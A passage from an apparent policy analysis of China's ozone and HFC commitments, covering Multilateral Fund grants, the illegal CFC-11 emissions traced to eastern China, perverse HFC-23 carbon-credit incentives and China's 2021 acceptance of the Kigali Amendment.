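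Foreign investment has mattered more for HFOs. In 2015 two Chinese plants were making or preparing to make HFO-1234yf, and both had a foreign owner or partner. The patents were still new, and a Chinese company that waited for them to expire would have missed years of sales to countries already restricting HFCs. In 2024 China made 36,000 tonnes of HFOs and related chemicals, including about 11,000 tonnes of HFO-1234yf. Its production quota for HFCs that year was 783,000 tonnes.

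China now develops some of this technology itself. In 2024 two Chinese research institutes announced the country's first large facility for converting HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, according to the state-owned chemical group ChemChina (2024). A UNIDO official told CGTN that the agency's work with China had moved from "technical assistance" to "technical cooperation", and that other developing countries could afford Chinese technology more easily.

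### Substitutes that did the same job

This bargain was easier because the substitutes did the same job as the banned chemicals and sharing them gave China no obvious military advantage. Both facts matter for any comparison with AI.

HFC-134a closely matched CFC-12 in its main physical properties, was not flammable and had low toxicity, so China could give up CFCs and still refrigerate food, air-condition buildings and expand its appliance industry. Early forecasts were that HFC-134a would cost three to eight times as much as CFCs. By 2015 it cost about $7 a kilogram, slightly more than double the old CFC price after adjusting for inflation. Users also needed less of it than expected. Seidel and colleagues cite estimates that other fluorocarbons replaced only 15–20% of the banned chemicals. Recycling, leak repairs and different methods, such as making foam with water, eliminated the need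 for the rest.

The substitute was a poorer match in fire protection. Jha and Hoffmann report that HFC-227ea was at least 40% less effective than halon-1301, more toxic and about three times as expensive. India's remaining users of halon-1301 included defence installations, so it is the closest thing to a military technology in this history. But a less effective fire extinguisher would have posed little threat to a rival army. Companies that refused to share their processes were protecting sales, so a higher price, a share of the business or a limit on exports could in principle settle their objections. Those terms would not necessarily satisfy a government that feared for its security.

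### Did the grants build a competitor?

Donors could reasonably object that their taxpayers had helped a commercial rival. The Xi'an plant is the clearest example, since China used part of a grant for closing CFC plants to build a plant that made a CFC replacement. The other $133 million of that grant could have helped less visibly, because owners compensated for closing their plants could invest the money in new products.

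American producers complained about unfairly low prices for Chinese HFC-134a, not about the Fund. Their case led to an anti-dumping duty, a tax on imports sold too cheaply. USITC's *1,1,1,2-Tetrafluoroethane (R-134a)* records the decision to keep the duty after a 2022 review, because removing it would probably harm American industry. The coalition behind the case included Chemours and Arkema, which both had HFO projects in China.

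The Fund had some safeguards against subsidising exporters. When it calculated compensation for a CFC plant, it took account of the plant's foreign ownership and its sales to developed countries. Its rules also allowed it to pay for new plants making substitutes only up to the capacity a country had lost.

Donors had also accepted from the beginning that recipients would keep their industries. Under the list of eligible costs adopted in London, the Fund was to consider each country's industrial strategy and how to avoid "deindustrialization and loss of export revenues". China would have been much less likely to close its plants if the treaty had left it permanently dependent on DuPont and ICI.

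The objection is therefore partly right. The grants helped some Chinese producers change products, but China's low costs and large market would probably have made it a strong competitor anyway. Donors could have demanded limits on exports in return for their money, but Indian producers had already turned down a licence with such limits.

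## Illegal CFC-11 and HFC-23 emissions: what the payments failed to prevent

By 2010 China had closed its CFC plants with the Fund's money, and governments were reporting almost no CFC production anywhere. But CFC-11 production resumed in about 2013, much of it in eastern China. Factories were also releasing large amounts of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, while governments reported that most of it was being destroyed. Scientists discovered both problems by measuring the air, after official production reports had failed to reveal them.

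### How air samples revealed new production

CFC-11 stays in the air for more than fifty years on average, long enough to spread around the world, so instruments at a few remote sites can track the global total. It disappears only when sunlight breaks it apart in the stratosphere. Once production stops, the only emissions come from the "bank", the CFC-11 still trapped in old foam and equipment.

CFC-11 lasts an average of 57.5 years in the atmosphere, so sunlight destroys about 1.7% of it each year. In the decade after 2002, the atmosphere held a little under six million tonnes, which means about 100,000 tonnes were destroyed each year. But the total fell by only 0.85% a year, or about 50,000 tonnes. Emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. If the decline slows while sunlight keeps destroying the gas at the same rate, emissions must have risen.

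Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in concentrations slowed from 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012 to 1.0 between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Their fuller calculation put emissions at 54,000 tonnes a year in the first period and 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Emissions should have been falling as the bank emptied, so they probably exceeded what the treaty should have achieved by more than that.

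A change in the winds could also slow the decline, by carrying less CFC-11 up to the stratosphere. Montzka and colleagues tested this with three-dimensional models of the atmosphere and found that it might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%. Most emissions come from the north, so a wider difference suggests that northern emissions had risen. None of the simulations with constant emissions reproduced this increase in the difference.

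Measurements at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. In autumn, some of the air that reaches the observatory has passed over that region and carries industrial gases such as HCFC-22. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at the observatory began to rise and fall with the levels of those gases.

Demolished buildings were an unlikely source, although their old insulating foam contains CFC-11. Rich countries used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, so demolition should have raised their emissions first, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. For leaks to explain the increase, the CFC-11 still held in products worldwide would also have had to escape twice as fast as it had fifteen years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

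### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote sites can measure the world's emissions but can't locate a factory. To do that, scientists need stations close enough to catch a plume of polluted air before it mixes into the atmosphere. Two stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, were close enough.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used weather data to trace each plume's path to the monitoring station, then looked for the pattern of emissions on the ground that best explained the measurements. In Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, the scientists wrote that eastern China's emissions in 2014–2017 were around 7,000 tonnes a year above the earlier level. Most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces.

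Two further teams followed the emissions through 2019. Their results appear in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs one of the two global measurement networks:

| Period | World emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure includes 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
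| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The changes in world emissions are more certain than the overlapping ranges suggest, because some errors affect every year in the same way. Emissions rose by 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes and then fell by 17,000 ± 7,000 tonnes. Eastern China accounted for about half of the rise and 60% of the fall (range 30% to 90%).

Nobody has identified where the rest came from. Few stations cover Africa, South America or the rest of Asia, so a factory there could have released CFC-11 undetected. The emissions could also have come from parts of China too far from Gosan and Hateruma for those stations to detect.

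CFC-11 emissions alone don't prove that eastern China was making the chemical, because firms there could have bought it elsewhere. But factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process usually produces some CFC-12. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, and they fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This is what would happen if factories stopped making CFC-11 first and foam makers then used up their stocks.

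### Why foam makers went back to CFC-11

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), the campaign group that had criticised the HCFC agreement, investigated who was using CFC-11. It contacted Chinese suppliers online, bought samples and had them tested. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reported that 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11 to make rigid polyurethane foam, mainly for insulating buildings. EIA had approached 21 producers, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018).

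Those 21 companies were not a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that six in seven Chinese foam makers were breaking the law. Still, the companies described the practice as common. One that claimed to be the largest supplier in its region said it used CFC-11 in 90–95% of its production, according to an EIA press release (2018). Independent laboratory tests later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from firms EIA had investigated.

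By then these firms were supposed to be using HCFC-141b, the usual replacement. According to Yang, China put pressure on its price by tightening fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012 and beginning to phase out HCFC-141b in 2013. Supplies shrank and the price rose. The trade magazine Global Insulation reported that one company told EIA HCFC-141b cost $150 a tonne more than CFC-11. Traders also told EIA's investigators that CFC-11 made better foam. EIA thought that as many as 3,500 small and medium-sized firms might have switched to CFC-11.

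By paying for the HCFC phaseout, the Fund probably helped create a market for the CFC-11 it had already paid China to give up. Each agreement controlled its own chemical, and the people who priced the HCFC cuts had apparently not considered that users might go back to CFC-11.

A firm that used 50 tonnes a year would have saved only $7,500 a year. Later in 2018, the authorities fined six firms a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $34,000 each at the exchange rate of the time. A fine of that size would offset the expected saving only if the firm had at least a 22% chance of being caught each year.

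The real chance of being caught was much lower. China uncovered 44 cases of illegal use of ozone-depleting substances from 2010 to mid-2018, or about five a year, according to China Daily, a state newspaper. If 3,500 firms were using CFC-11, as EIA thought possible, less than 0.2% of them would have been caught in a typical year. Even with 100 users, the chance would have been about 5%.

Foam makers were also hard to police. Around 50 licensed companies make China's ozone-depleting substances, and inspectors visit them often, but thousands of small firms make foam. They buy a liquid premixed with the blowing agent, so an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drum whether it contains CFC-11. Yang adds that regulators lacked the procedures, equipment and penalties to deal with the chemical because they had not expected it to return.

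That explanation is only partly convincing. Fourteen of the cases China uncovered between 2010 and mid-2018 involved CFC-11, and the authorities seized 84 tonnes of it. They had evidence that someone was still making the chemical, though perhaps not that the trade was so large.

### China's denial and its crackdown

China first attacked EIA's report. At the parties' meeting in Vienna in July 2018, the Chinese delegate objected to the group handing out copies, said that its data came from unreliable sources on social media and called on other countries to condemn its "baseless accusations". But the delegation praised the scientific rigour of the atmospheric study, while suggesting that scientists could alert the countries concerned before publishing. By then, China had followed up on 19 companies EIA had named. It had found no evidence against nine, was still investigating another nine and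 was waiting for test results on the last.

Within weeks the authorities had partly confirmed this. According to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the Chinese embassy in London reported in a letter that 12 of the companies were clear, one had tested positive and six remained under investigation. The embassy also mentioned two illegal producers. At the next meeting of the parties, in November, China conceded that its system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances was extremely weak.

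UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) contains China's account of the crackdown. Between August and October 2018, officials inspected 1,172 companies across the country and tested products from 394 of them. They found CFC-11 in materials at ten companies, and the authorities fined six after laboratory retests. In the summer of 2019, inspectors visited another 656 companies in 11 provinces, tested products from 322 and sent samples from 37 to laboratories.

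If all 37 had failed the first test, which the account implies but does not state clearly, the rate of suspicious results rose from under 3% to 11%. This suggests that the first campaign missed some offenders, and publicity had given firms several weeks' warning before the first inspections began. The increase does not show that use was spreading, because the second campaign concentrated on the provinces where foam making is most common.

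China also uncovered three production sites:

| Site | When found | CFC-11 seized (tonnes) | Carbon tetrachloride seized (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dandong, Liaoning, behind a seafood workshop | July 2018 | None reported | 145 |
| Mengzhou, Henan, in an idle machinery plant | July 2018 | 29.9 | 32.6 |
| Bo'ai, Henan, in an idle resin workshop | May 2019 | 13 | 70 |

All 29.9 tonnes came from Mengzhou, although several accounts divide the amount between the first two sites. The Dandong site had two sets of production equipment and no production records.

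The government then tried to make the trade harder to hide by monitoring the supply of carbon tetrachloride. An illegal CFC workshop can move to another village, but it still needs carbon tetrachloride from a Chinese producer or from abroad. The chemical is an unavoidable by-product of making some common solvents, and banning it would have shut down legal industries, so the environment ministry ordered all 16 companies that produced it to install meters that report their output continuously. Teams of officials stayed at the plants in two-week shifts until the meters were ready. Seven companies had installed them by September 2019.

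The ministry also distributed portable detectors to the provinces, trained 370 enforcement officers, set up six regional testing laboratories and began work on two more. Ten makers of HCFC-22 paid for a hotline with rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for information about illegal production. These companies had a commercial interest in reporting illegal competitors.

In 2019 the ministry also had to clarify that making a substance without a permit was illegal even if the substance had been phased out and permits for it no longer existed. Amendments in 2024 substantially increased the penalties and added new offences. China also prosecuted some of the producers, in what EIA called the first criminal case from the crackdown.

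### Why so little CFC-11 turned up

The two sites in Henan held 42.9 tonnes of CFC-11 between them. The treaty's technology experts estimated that illegal producers were making 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, according to Cooling Post. EIA argued that the three sites were far too small to account for that much production.

Production must have been much higher than emissions because most of the CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years. NOAA's factsheet estimates that about 75,000 tonnes had been added to eastern China's bank by 2019, with a range of 46,000 to 112,000. That averages 12,500 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. With the extra 7,000 tonnes that escaped each year, eastern China's production was about 20,000 tonnes a year. If the region accounted for about half of the world's illegal output, the global total would have been around 40,000 tonnes a year, at the bottom of the experts'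 range.

The top of the range is harder to believe. At 70,000 tonnes, hidden factories around the world would have been making more than China's entire legal CFC industry did at its peak in 1998, when it made about 55,000 tonnes. EIA's estimate for China, 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year, is often compared with these numbers, but sources disagree about what it measures. Yang treats it as emissions, while Dialogue Earth reports it as production. The estimate would account for most of the global increase if it measures emissions, but it is too low to do so if it measures production.

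Seized stock is also a poor measure of annual output, because a workshop that sells its product quickly keeps little of it on site. At 20,000 tonnes a year, the 42.9 tonnes would be less than one day's production. Traders also told EIA that some producers moved their equipment to avoid inspectors, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*.

But this cannot explain the whole gap. Producing twenty thousand tonnes a year would require many small workshops or a few large ones, and China has publicly identified only three sites since the scandal broke. Either inspectors missed most of the producers, or most closed before inspectors arrived. The early drop in carbon tetrachloride emissions supports the second explanation, because it suggests that production was already falling in 2017 and 2018. EIA (2021) reported that the exact scale of the emissions and the size of the bank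 were still unknown.

### Whether the Fund took money back

There is no clear evidence that the Fund withheld or reclaimed any money over the illegal CFC-11. UNEP's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*, delivered to the parties in 2019, gives the fullest account of the Committee's response and does not mention a penalty. The chair said the Committee had discussed the emissions at length, welcomed China's plans for better enforcement, and suggested that China hire an outside consultant to study what had led to the illegal production. China agreed to report back at two later meetings.

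That silence does not rule out a delayed payment or tougher conditions in a later agreement. But Yang concludes that China avoided both formal blame and a penalty, and its funding continued. In December 2024 the Committee was still approving money for China's HCFC production plan.

The threat of a penalty was real in 2018. Japan warned that it might struggle to keep supporting the Fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. Samoa's delegate said that small island states' efforts would be wasted if the big producers did not comply. The parties asked the treaty's secretariat to review the problem with the Fund, and Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* noted that the review could lead to financial penalties or to more help with the cost of compliance.

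The Fund could do little to punish China over CFCs because the World Bank's CFC project had ended in 2013, leaving no instalments to withhold. The Fund could have demanded a refund, but only with proof that China had broken the agreement. A United Nations spokesman quoted in Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* indicated that the parties would not punish anyone until the findings had been independently verified.

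The donors could instead have put pressure on the government by withholding the HCFC money, but that would have slowed the conversion of foam factories away from HCFC-141b, whose shortage had helped cause the problem. A harsh penalty would also have given China a reason to keep denying the evidence. China cooperated, but other countries may have concluded that they too would be treated leniently once the last instalment had been paid.

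### How carbon credits rewarded making HFC-23

Plants can produce HFC-23 without breaking any law. Making HCFC-22 always creates some as an unintended byproduct, roughly 1.5% to 4% of the HCFC-22 by weight. HFC-23 has almost no market, so most plants vented it for decades. A tonne of it causes as much warming as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Destroying HFC-23 is cheap, and rich countries began paying for its destruction through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The CDM was separate from the Fund. A project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent it kept out of the air, and could sell the credit to a company or government in a developed country. China had 11 of the 19 registered HFC-23 projects.

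The Fund negotiated payments based on the extra cost of making a change, while the CDM paid the market price of a credit, whatever the change had cost. Michael Wara's *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) estimated that HFC-23 credits would bring in about €4.7 billion by 2012, for work that probably cost less than €100 million. Plants could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling HCFC-22.

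At €10 a credit, €4.7 billion would buy 470 million credits, so each credit cost at most about 21 cents to earn. The table shows the incentive for a Chinese plant, using the warming factor of 11,700 that the CDM applied at the time. China took 65% of the revenue from these credits as a levy.

| HFC-23 made with each tonne of HCFC-22 | Credits | Sale value | Plant's share after levy | Cost of destruction | Plant's profit |
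|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kg | 176 | €1,755 | €614 | €37 | €577 |
| 30 kg | 351 | €3,510 | €1,229 | €75 | €1,154 |

A plant manager who cut waste from 30 to 15 kilograms per tonne of HCFC-22 would have cost the company €577 for each tonne produced. The Fund's method would have covered only the cost of destruction, so the company would have gained nothing by making more waste.

The CDM's designers had foreseen this danger, so they admitted only plants that had already been running for several years and limited credits based on a plant's past HCFC-22 output and a waste rate of 3%. These rules made it harder to build a plant just to earn credits, but a plant with a lower waste rate could still earn more by letting the rate rise to 3%.

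Some plants appear to have made extra HFC-23 to earn credits for destroying it. Lambert Schneider, in *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (2011), found in the projects' monitoring data that waste rates were lower in periods when plants could not claim credits. Yang says more bluntly that producers deliberately made HFC-23 so that they could burn it for money. Schneider's evidence is stronger for the plants whose waste rates changed with the crediting rules than for the whole industry, because changes in equipment or operating conditions can also affect those rates.

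The credits did keep a lot of HFC-23 out of the air. Creating an extra tonne and then destroying it did no direct damage to the climate, but the resulting credit allowed a buyer in Europe, for example, to release more carbon dioxide in return for a cut that had never happened. Income from the credits also made HCFC-22 more profitable just before the Fund began paying China to make less of it.

### What happened when the credits lost their value

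The European Union, the main market for the credits, stopped accepting those from HFC-23 projects in 2013. Credit prices had already collapsed. The plants still had incinerators, but running them now cost money and earned very little.

China then offered subsidies for destroying HFC-23, and in 2016 India ordered its producers to destroy it at their own expense. Both governments reported rapid progress. In *Increase in Global Emissions of HFC-23 despite Near-Total Expected Reductions* (2020), Kieran Stanley and colleagues calculated that these programmes should have cut world emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017. But their measurements showed emissions of 15,900 tonnes in 2018, give or take 900, more than in any earlier year and equivalent to about 235 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

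Stanley and colleagues suggested that plants may have destroyed less than they reported, or that somebody may have been making undeclared HCFC-22. Measurements of global emissions can't distinguish between these explanations. The first calls for better checks on incinerators at known plants, and the second for a search for unknown plants.

Hyeri Park and colleagues (2023) used measurements from Gosan to estimate that eastern China's HFC-23 emissions rose from about 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to about 9,500 in 2019. The 2019 figure was more than half of the world total, even though China was reporting that many of its plants destroyed nearly all of their HFC-23.

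The Kigali Amendment introduced a requirement that parties destroy the HFC-23 from their HCFC and HFC plants "to the extent practicable", using approved technology. The requirement applied from January 2020, or from the date a party joined if that was later, and took effect for China in September 2021. The Fund had started to prepare projects to control the gas by 2019. Plants that had earned carbon credits already owned incinerators, so donors had good reason to question how much extra cost was left to pay.

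Ben Adam and colleagues (2024) estimate that world HFC-23 emissions have since fallen, from about 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023. A cut of only 19% in four years is hard to reconcile with a general duty to destroy the gas. At the parties' meeting in 2024, the United States proposed a decision on the emissions and China responded with its own draft before they agreed on a text. Yang reads this as a sign that other countries now suspect China first whenever unexplained emissions appear.

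### Illegal sales, excessive rewards and unchecked reports

These emissions did not all result from a single failure of payments to China. The CFC-11 producers were breaking Chinese law, and there is no evidence that the Fund had paid them. Their customers switched to CFC-11 because the legal chemical had become more expensive and the chance of being caught was tiny. A larger grant to the licensed CFC plants would not have changed that, but cheaper substitutes for small foam makers and inspections that included product tests might have.

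The HFC-23 credits created the opposite problem. The plants were registered, outside auditors checked their figures, and most of the destruction they claimed probably took place. With more accurate measurement, each plant would have received exactly the credits it had earned, but it would still have had a reason to make more waste. Removing that reason meant either paying only the cost of destruction, as the Fund would have done, or requiring destruction without paying for it.

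The emissions after 2014 had another cause. By then the reward for making extra HFC-23 had mostly gone, and governments had programmes to destroy it, but outsiders had few ways to check whether an incinerator was running. A plant could save money by switching it off, and a ministry had little reason to question a good result. The continuous meters that China installed for carbon tetrachloride would help if plants also fitted them to their HFC-23 pipes and vents, and if someone other than the owner could see the data.

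The Fund's audits had a similar weakness in the case of CFC-11, because they covered only the licensed plants, which really had closed.

### Did the treaty correct itself?

There is a strong case that the illegal CFC-11 emissions were detected and reduced in time to limit the harm to the ozone layer. Emissions rose from 2013, scientists reported the increase in 2018, and by 2019 emissions had returned to their earlier level. In 2019 and early 2020, the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell by 1.0% a year, the fastest decline since measurements began in the late 1970s. NOAA expects the illegal production to add less than 2.5% to the chlorine from long-lived gases in the atmosphere. If the reductions last, the world has avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

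China also changed its behaviour quickly without a formal finding against it. It denied EIA's accusations in July 2018, but within about a year it had invited the group to an event on enforcement. Yang notes that China's reforms covered everything EIA had recommended. A treaty that began with sanctions might have achieved less.

But much of the correction came from outside the treaty. NOAA and university scientists ran the measurements for their own research, and a campaign group found the users. At the 2018 meeting, one government called it alarming that the treaty's own institutions had not detected the emissions. It was also luck that there was a monitoring station downwind of the factories. Without one, scientists would have known that emissions had risen but not where to look.

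CFC-11 production in eastern China seems to have started falling in 2017, before the study in May 2018 and the raids in July. Other pressure on polluting factories may have begun the decline, and the publicity and inspections may then have finished it. The crackdown probably had some effect, because world emissions fell sharply between 2018 and 2019.

In 2019, CFC-11 emissions were still 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what scientists would have expected without illegal production. Some of the excess came from foam that firms had already made, which will leak for decades whatever inspectors do.

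HFC-23 has proved harder to control than CFC-11. The treaty has so far not stopped most of the emissions, even though scientists have published the discrepancy since 2020, the gas comes from a limited number of large plants, and the technology to destroy it exists. One difference is that nobody is allowed to make CFC-11 for foam, so any new production is plainly illegal. With HFC-23, a government can argue about what is practicable, and each plant's operator can blame other plants for the gas in the air.

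The parties have started paying for better monitoring. In 2024 they approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new stations. In July 2026 the Executive Committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional monitoring and made the World Meteorological Organization an implementing agency, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). The committee approved another $1.8 million to keep three stations running.

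The $9.25 million is only about 2% of what the Fund provided for the World Bank project that ended China's CFC and halon production. The pilots should help fill some of the gaps that left the source of half the CFC-11 increase unknown. A station can only narrow the search to a region, so finding the plant still depends on the government of the country where it stands.

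## China's acceptance of the Kigali Amendment in 2021

In 1991 China asked rich countries for money and substitutes. When it accepted limits on HFCs thirty years later, it was making most of the world's HFCs. It accepted the Kigali Amendment before the United States did, and before the Fund had settled its detailed rules for paying for HFC cuts. The prospect of grants still mattered to China's decision, but less than it had in 1991.

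### From refusal to agreement

In 2009, the island states of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the ozone treaty, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). The United States, Canada and Mexico backed the idea with a joint proposal. China, India and Brazil refused to open formal negotiations, arguing that HFCs do not damage the ozone layer and therefore belonged in the climate talks.

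The choice of treaty mattered because the Kyoto Protocol required no cuts from developing countries, whereas the Montreal Protocol would set them a timetable for cutting HFCs. Supporters of an amendment argued that the ozone treaty had created the demand for HFCs. They also cited the Vienna Convention, the Montreal Protocol's parent treaty, which obliges countries to prevent harm from changes to the ozone layer. The Ozone Secretariat notes that this obligation covers changes in the climate that affect the layer.

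China's position first shifted in June 2013, when Xi Jinping and Barack Obama met in California and agreed to work together to phase down HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. Countries would continue to report their emissions under the climate treaties. That wording let China change its position without conceding that the climate talks were the wrong place for HFCs. In September the two presidents agreed to support a formal negotiating group.

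The Executive Committee had approved up to $385 million for China's HCFC producers two months before the California meeting. No evidence links the two, but the agreement would have reassured Chinese officials that the Fund still paid for large closures.

In 2015 the parties agreed to negotiate an amendment the following year. To speed up the talks, a group of governments offered $27 million in September 2016 to help developing countries that accepted an early freeze, and philanthropists added $53 million for energy efficiency. This $80 million was for the whole developing world, so it was far too small to change China's position.

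The parties adopted the amendment in Kigali on 15 October 2016. For the first time, they divided developing countries into two groups. Most of them, including China, took the earlier timetable. Ten countries in the Middle East and South Asia, including India, took the later one, partly because some substitutes work less well in hot climates.

China did not ratify the amendment for almost five years. Xi announced the decision in April 2021 on a video call with the leaders of France and Germany, and China deposited its instrument of acceptance with the United Nations on 17 June. The amendment takes effect for a new party on the ninetieth day after it deposits its instrument, which for China was 15 September.

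### How the baseline leaves room for growth

China's limits are percentages of a baseline with two parts:

baseline = average HFCs in 2020–2022 + 65% of the HCFC baseline

There is one baseline for production and another for consumption. Both count each gas by its warming effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The parties included HCFCs in the formula because factories still using them would need a replacement, which for many of them would be an HFC. The 65% matches the share of the HCFC baseline that developing countries could still produce and use from 2020, after a required 35% cut. But in 2020 and 2022 China was making only 52–55% of its HCFC baseline, so the formula counted more HCFCs than China was making.

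China's environment ministry put the production baseline at 1,853 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in its quota plan for 2024. The HCFC part can be estimated from figures given earlier. China's HCFC production baseline of 29,122 ODP tonnes is about 417,000 tonnes of chemical. At an average warming effect 1,860 times that of carbon dioxide, this equals about 776 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The HFC baseline includes 65% of that, or about 505 million tonnes. China's average HFC production in 2020–2022 must then have been about 1,348 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

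| From | Cut from baseline | Production limit (million tonnes) | Compared with average HFC output in 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Freeze | 1,853 | 37% higher |
| 2029 | 10% | 1,668 | 24% higher |
| 2035 | 30% | 1,297 | 4% lower |
| 2040 | 50% | 927 | 31% lower |
| 2045 | 80% | 371 | 73% lower |

On this estimate, the treaty will not require China to cut production below its 2020–2022 level until 2035, fourteen years after China accepted the amendment. Without the HCFC part, the freeze itself would have capped production at 1,348 million tonnes.

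The national limit counts HFCs by their warming effect, so manufacturers can use more refrigerant if they switch to types that warm the climate less. R-410A, a common air-conditioner refrigerant, is an equal mixture of HFC-32 and HFC-125 and warms the climate about 2,088 times as much as carbon dioxide. HFC-32 alone warms it 675 times as much. A factory that switches from the mixture to pure HFC-32 uses 68% less of the limit per tonne, so China can cut its total while making more air conditioners.

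The formula also rewarded producers for making more HFCs before the limits began. The parties had chosen the baseline years in 2016. Chinese firms expected their quotas to depend on their output in those years, so they competed for market share even when prices were very low.

HFC production and consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022 and then fell, well before the treaty required any cuts. The Ozone Secretariat calls this "a significant achievement". But some of the fall probably happened because 2022 was the last baseline year for China's group, so countries in it could no longer raise their limits by producing more.

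### Why India took a later timetable

China and India had jointly demanded money and later resisted HFC controls. Yang's *Growing Apart* (2023), an article on the two countries at Kigali, examines how their positions diverged.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified | June 2021 | September 2021 |
| HFC baseline years | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| HCFC part of the baseline | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze | 2024 | 2028 |
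| Cut of 10% | 2029 | 2032 |
| Cut of 30% | 2035 | 2042 |
| Final cut | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

India had wanted still more time. Its 2015 proposal would have set the baseline in 2028–2030 and started the freeze in 2031.

Later baseline years help a country whose industry is growing because they give it a higher baseline. If HFC output rises by 10% a year, it is 46% higher after four years. Had China taken India's baseline years and kept growing at that rate, its production baseline would have been about 2,480 million tonnes, a third more than it has now. China gave up the chance of that higher baseline, although its final cut is slightly smaller than India's.

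The state of the two countries' industries explains much of this. China already dominated world HFC production, so an early baseline fixed its limits while its output was high. India had few HFC producers, and much of its demand was still to come. Its cooling demand could more than double by 2035 under current policies, according to The Indian Express. An Indian company that had only recently learned to make one generation of refrigerants also had good reason to delay switching to the next.

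Yang describes China as a developmental state, which may also help explain why it accepted the amendment. The environment ministry had already used quotas and bans on new capacity to manage two earlier phaseouts. It could expect to plan this one with a small number of large producers, many of which were also developing substitutes. India's government had fewer such tools.

India had the same claim on the Fund as China, so the promise of money can't explain why the two countries chose different dates.

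### Did money buy China's acceptance?

In 2021, the cost of complying in the early years looked low, as the table of limits shows, so a smaller payment was enough to meet the participation condition.

China accepted the amendment without knowing what price the Fund would pay per kilogram. The parties had promised in Kigali, as they had in London in 1990, that the Fund would meet developing countries' agreed incremental costs, but the Executive Committee was still arguing over the detailed cost guidelines. China also had no agreement comparable to the $150 million one for closing its CFC plants.

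China had been in a similar position in 1991, when it joined the Montreal Protocol on a promise of funding with no amount set. By 2021, thirty years of experience with the Fund had made the promise more credible, and China needed foreign equipment far less. Developing countries would probably not have agreed to any amendment in 2016 without the promise of funding, but the promise is a much less convincing explanation for why China ratified when it did.

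**Industrial advantage.** Quotas can enrich the firms that hold them, because prices rise when the government limits total output while demand keeps growing. The price of HFC-32 in China more than doubled during 2024, the first year of quotas, though strong demand for air conditioners and the shrinking supply of HCFC-22 also pushed it up.

If the HFC price rises by 10,000 yuan a tonne, producers with quotas for 100,000 tonnes earn an extra one billion yuan a year, about $140 million. Each year's gain nearly equals the whole CFC production grant, and Chinese air-conditioner makers and foreign customers, rather than donors, pay for it. Producers therefore had reason to accept a limit once they had secured a large share of the quotas.

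Exports were another reason to accept the amendment, which bans trade in HFCs with countries outside it from 2033. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. China exports roughly half of the HFCs it makes, and if it had stayed out, it would eventually have lost almost all its foreign customers. The ban was 12 years away in 2021, but the expected loss was still substantial for the world's largest HFC exporter. At a discount rate of 5%, $100 of trade lost in 2033 was worth about $56 in 2021.

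The parties have shown some willingness to restrict trade. In 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade HCFCs with other parties, the first time they had taken this step (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026, *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*). But North Korea is a small market, and restricting trade with China would cost the other parties far more.

In September 2020, Xi had pledged that China would be carbon neutral by 2060. Accepting the Kigali Amendment soon afterwards gave China a concrete climate step that required little of coal, steel or cement, the industries where cuts would hurt most. Announcing it to Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel also pleased European governments that wanted China to do more.

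American diplomacy seems to have mattered more in 2013 than in 2021. The Obama–Xi understanding ended China's refusal to negotiate, and an agreement on refrigerants was a fairly easy success for the first meeting between the two presidents. By 2021 relations were poor. John Kerry, the American climate envoy, was in Shanghai for talks when Xi announced the decision, so the United States may have influenced the timing. But it did not ratify the amendment until October 2022, so China was not responding to an American commitment.

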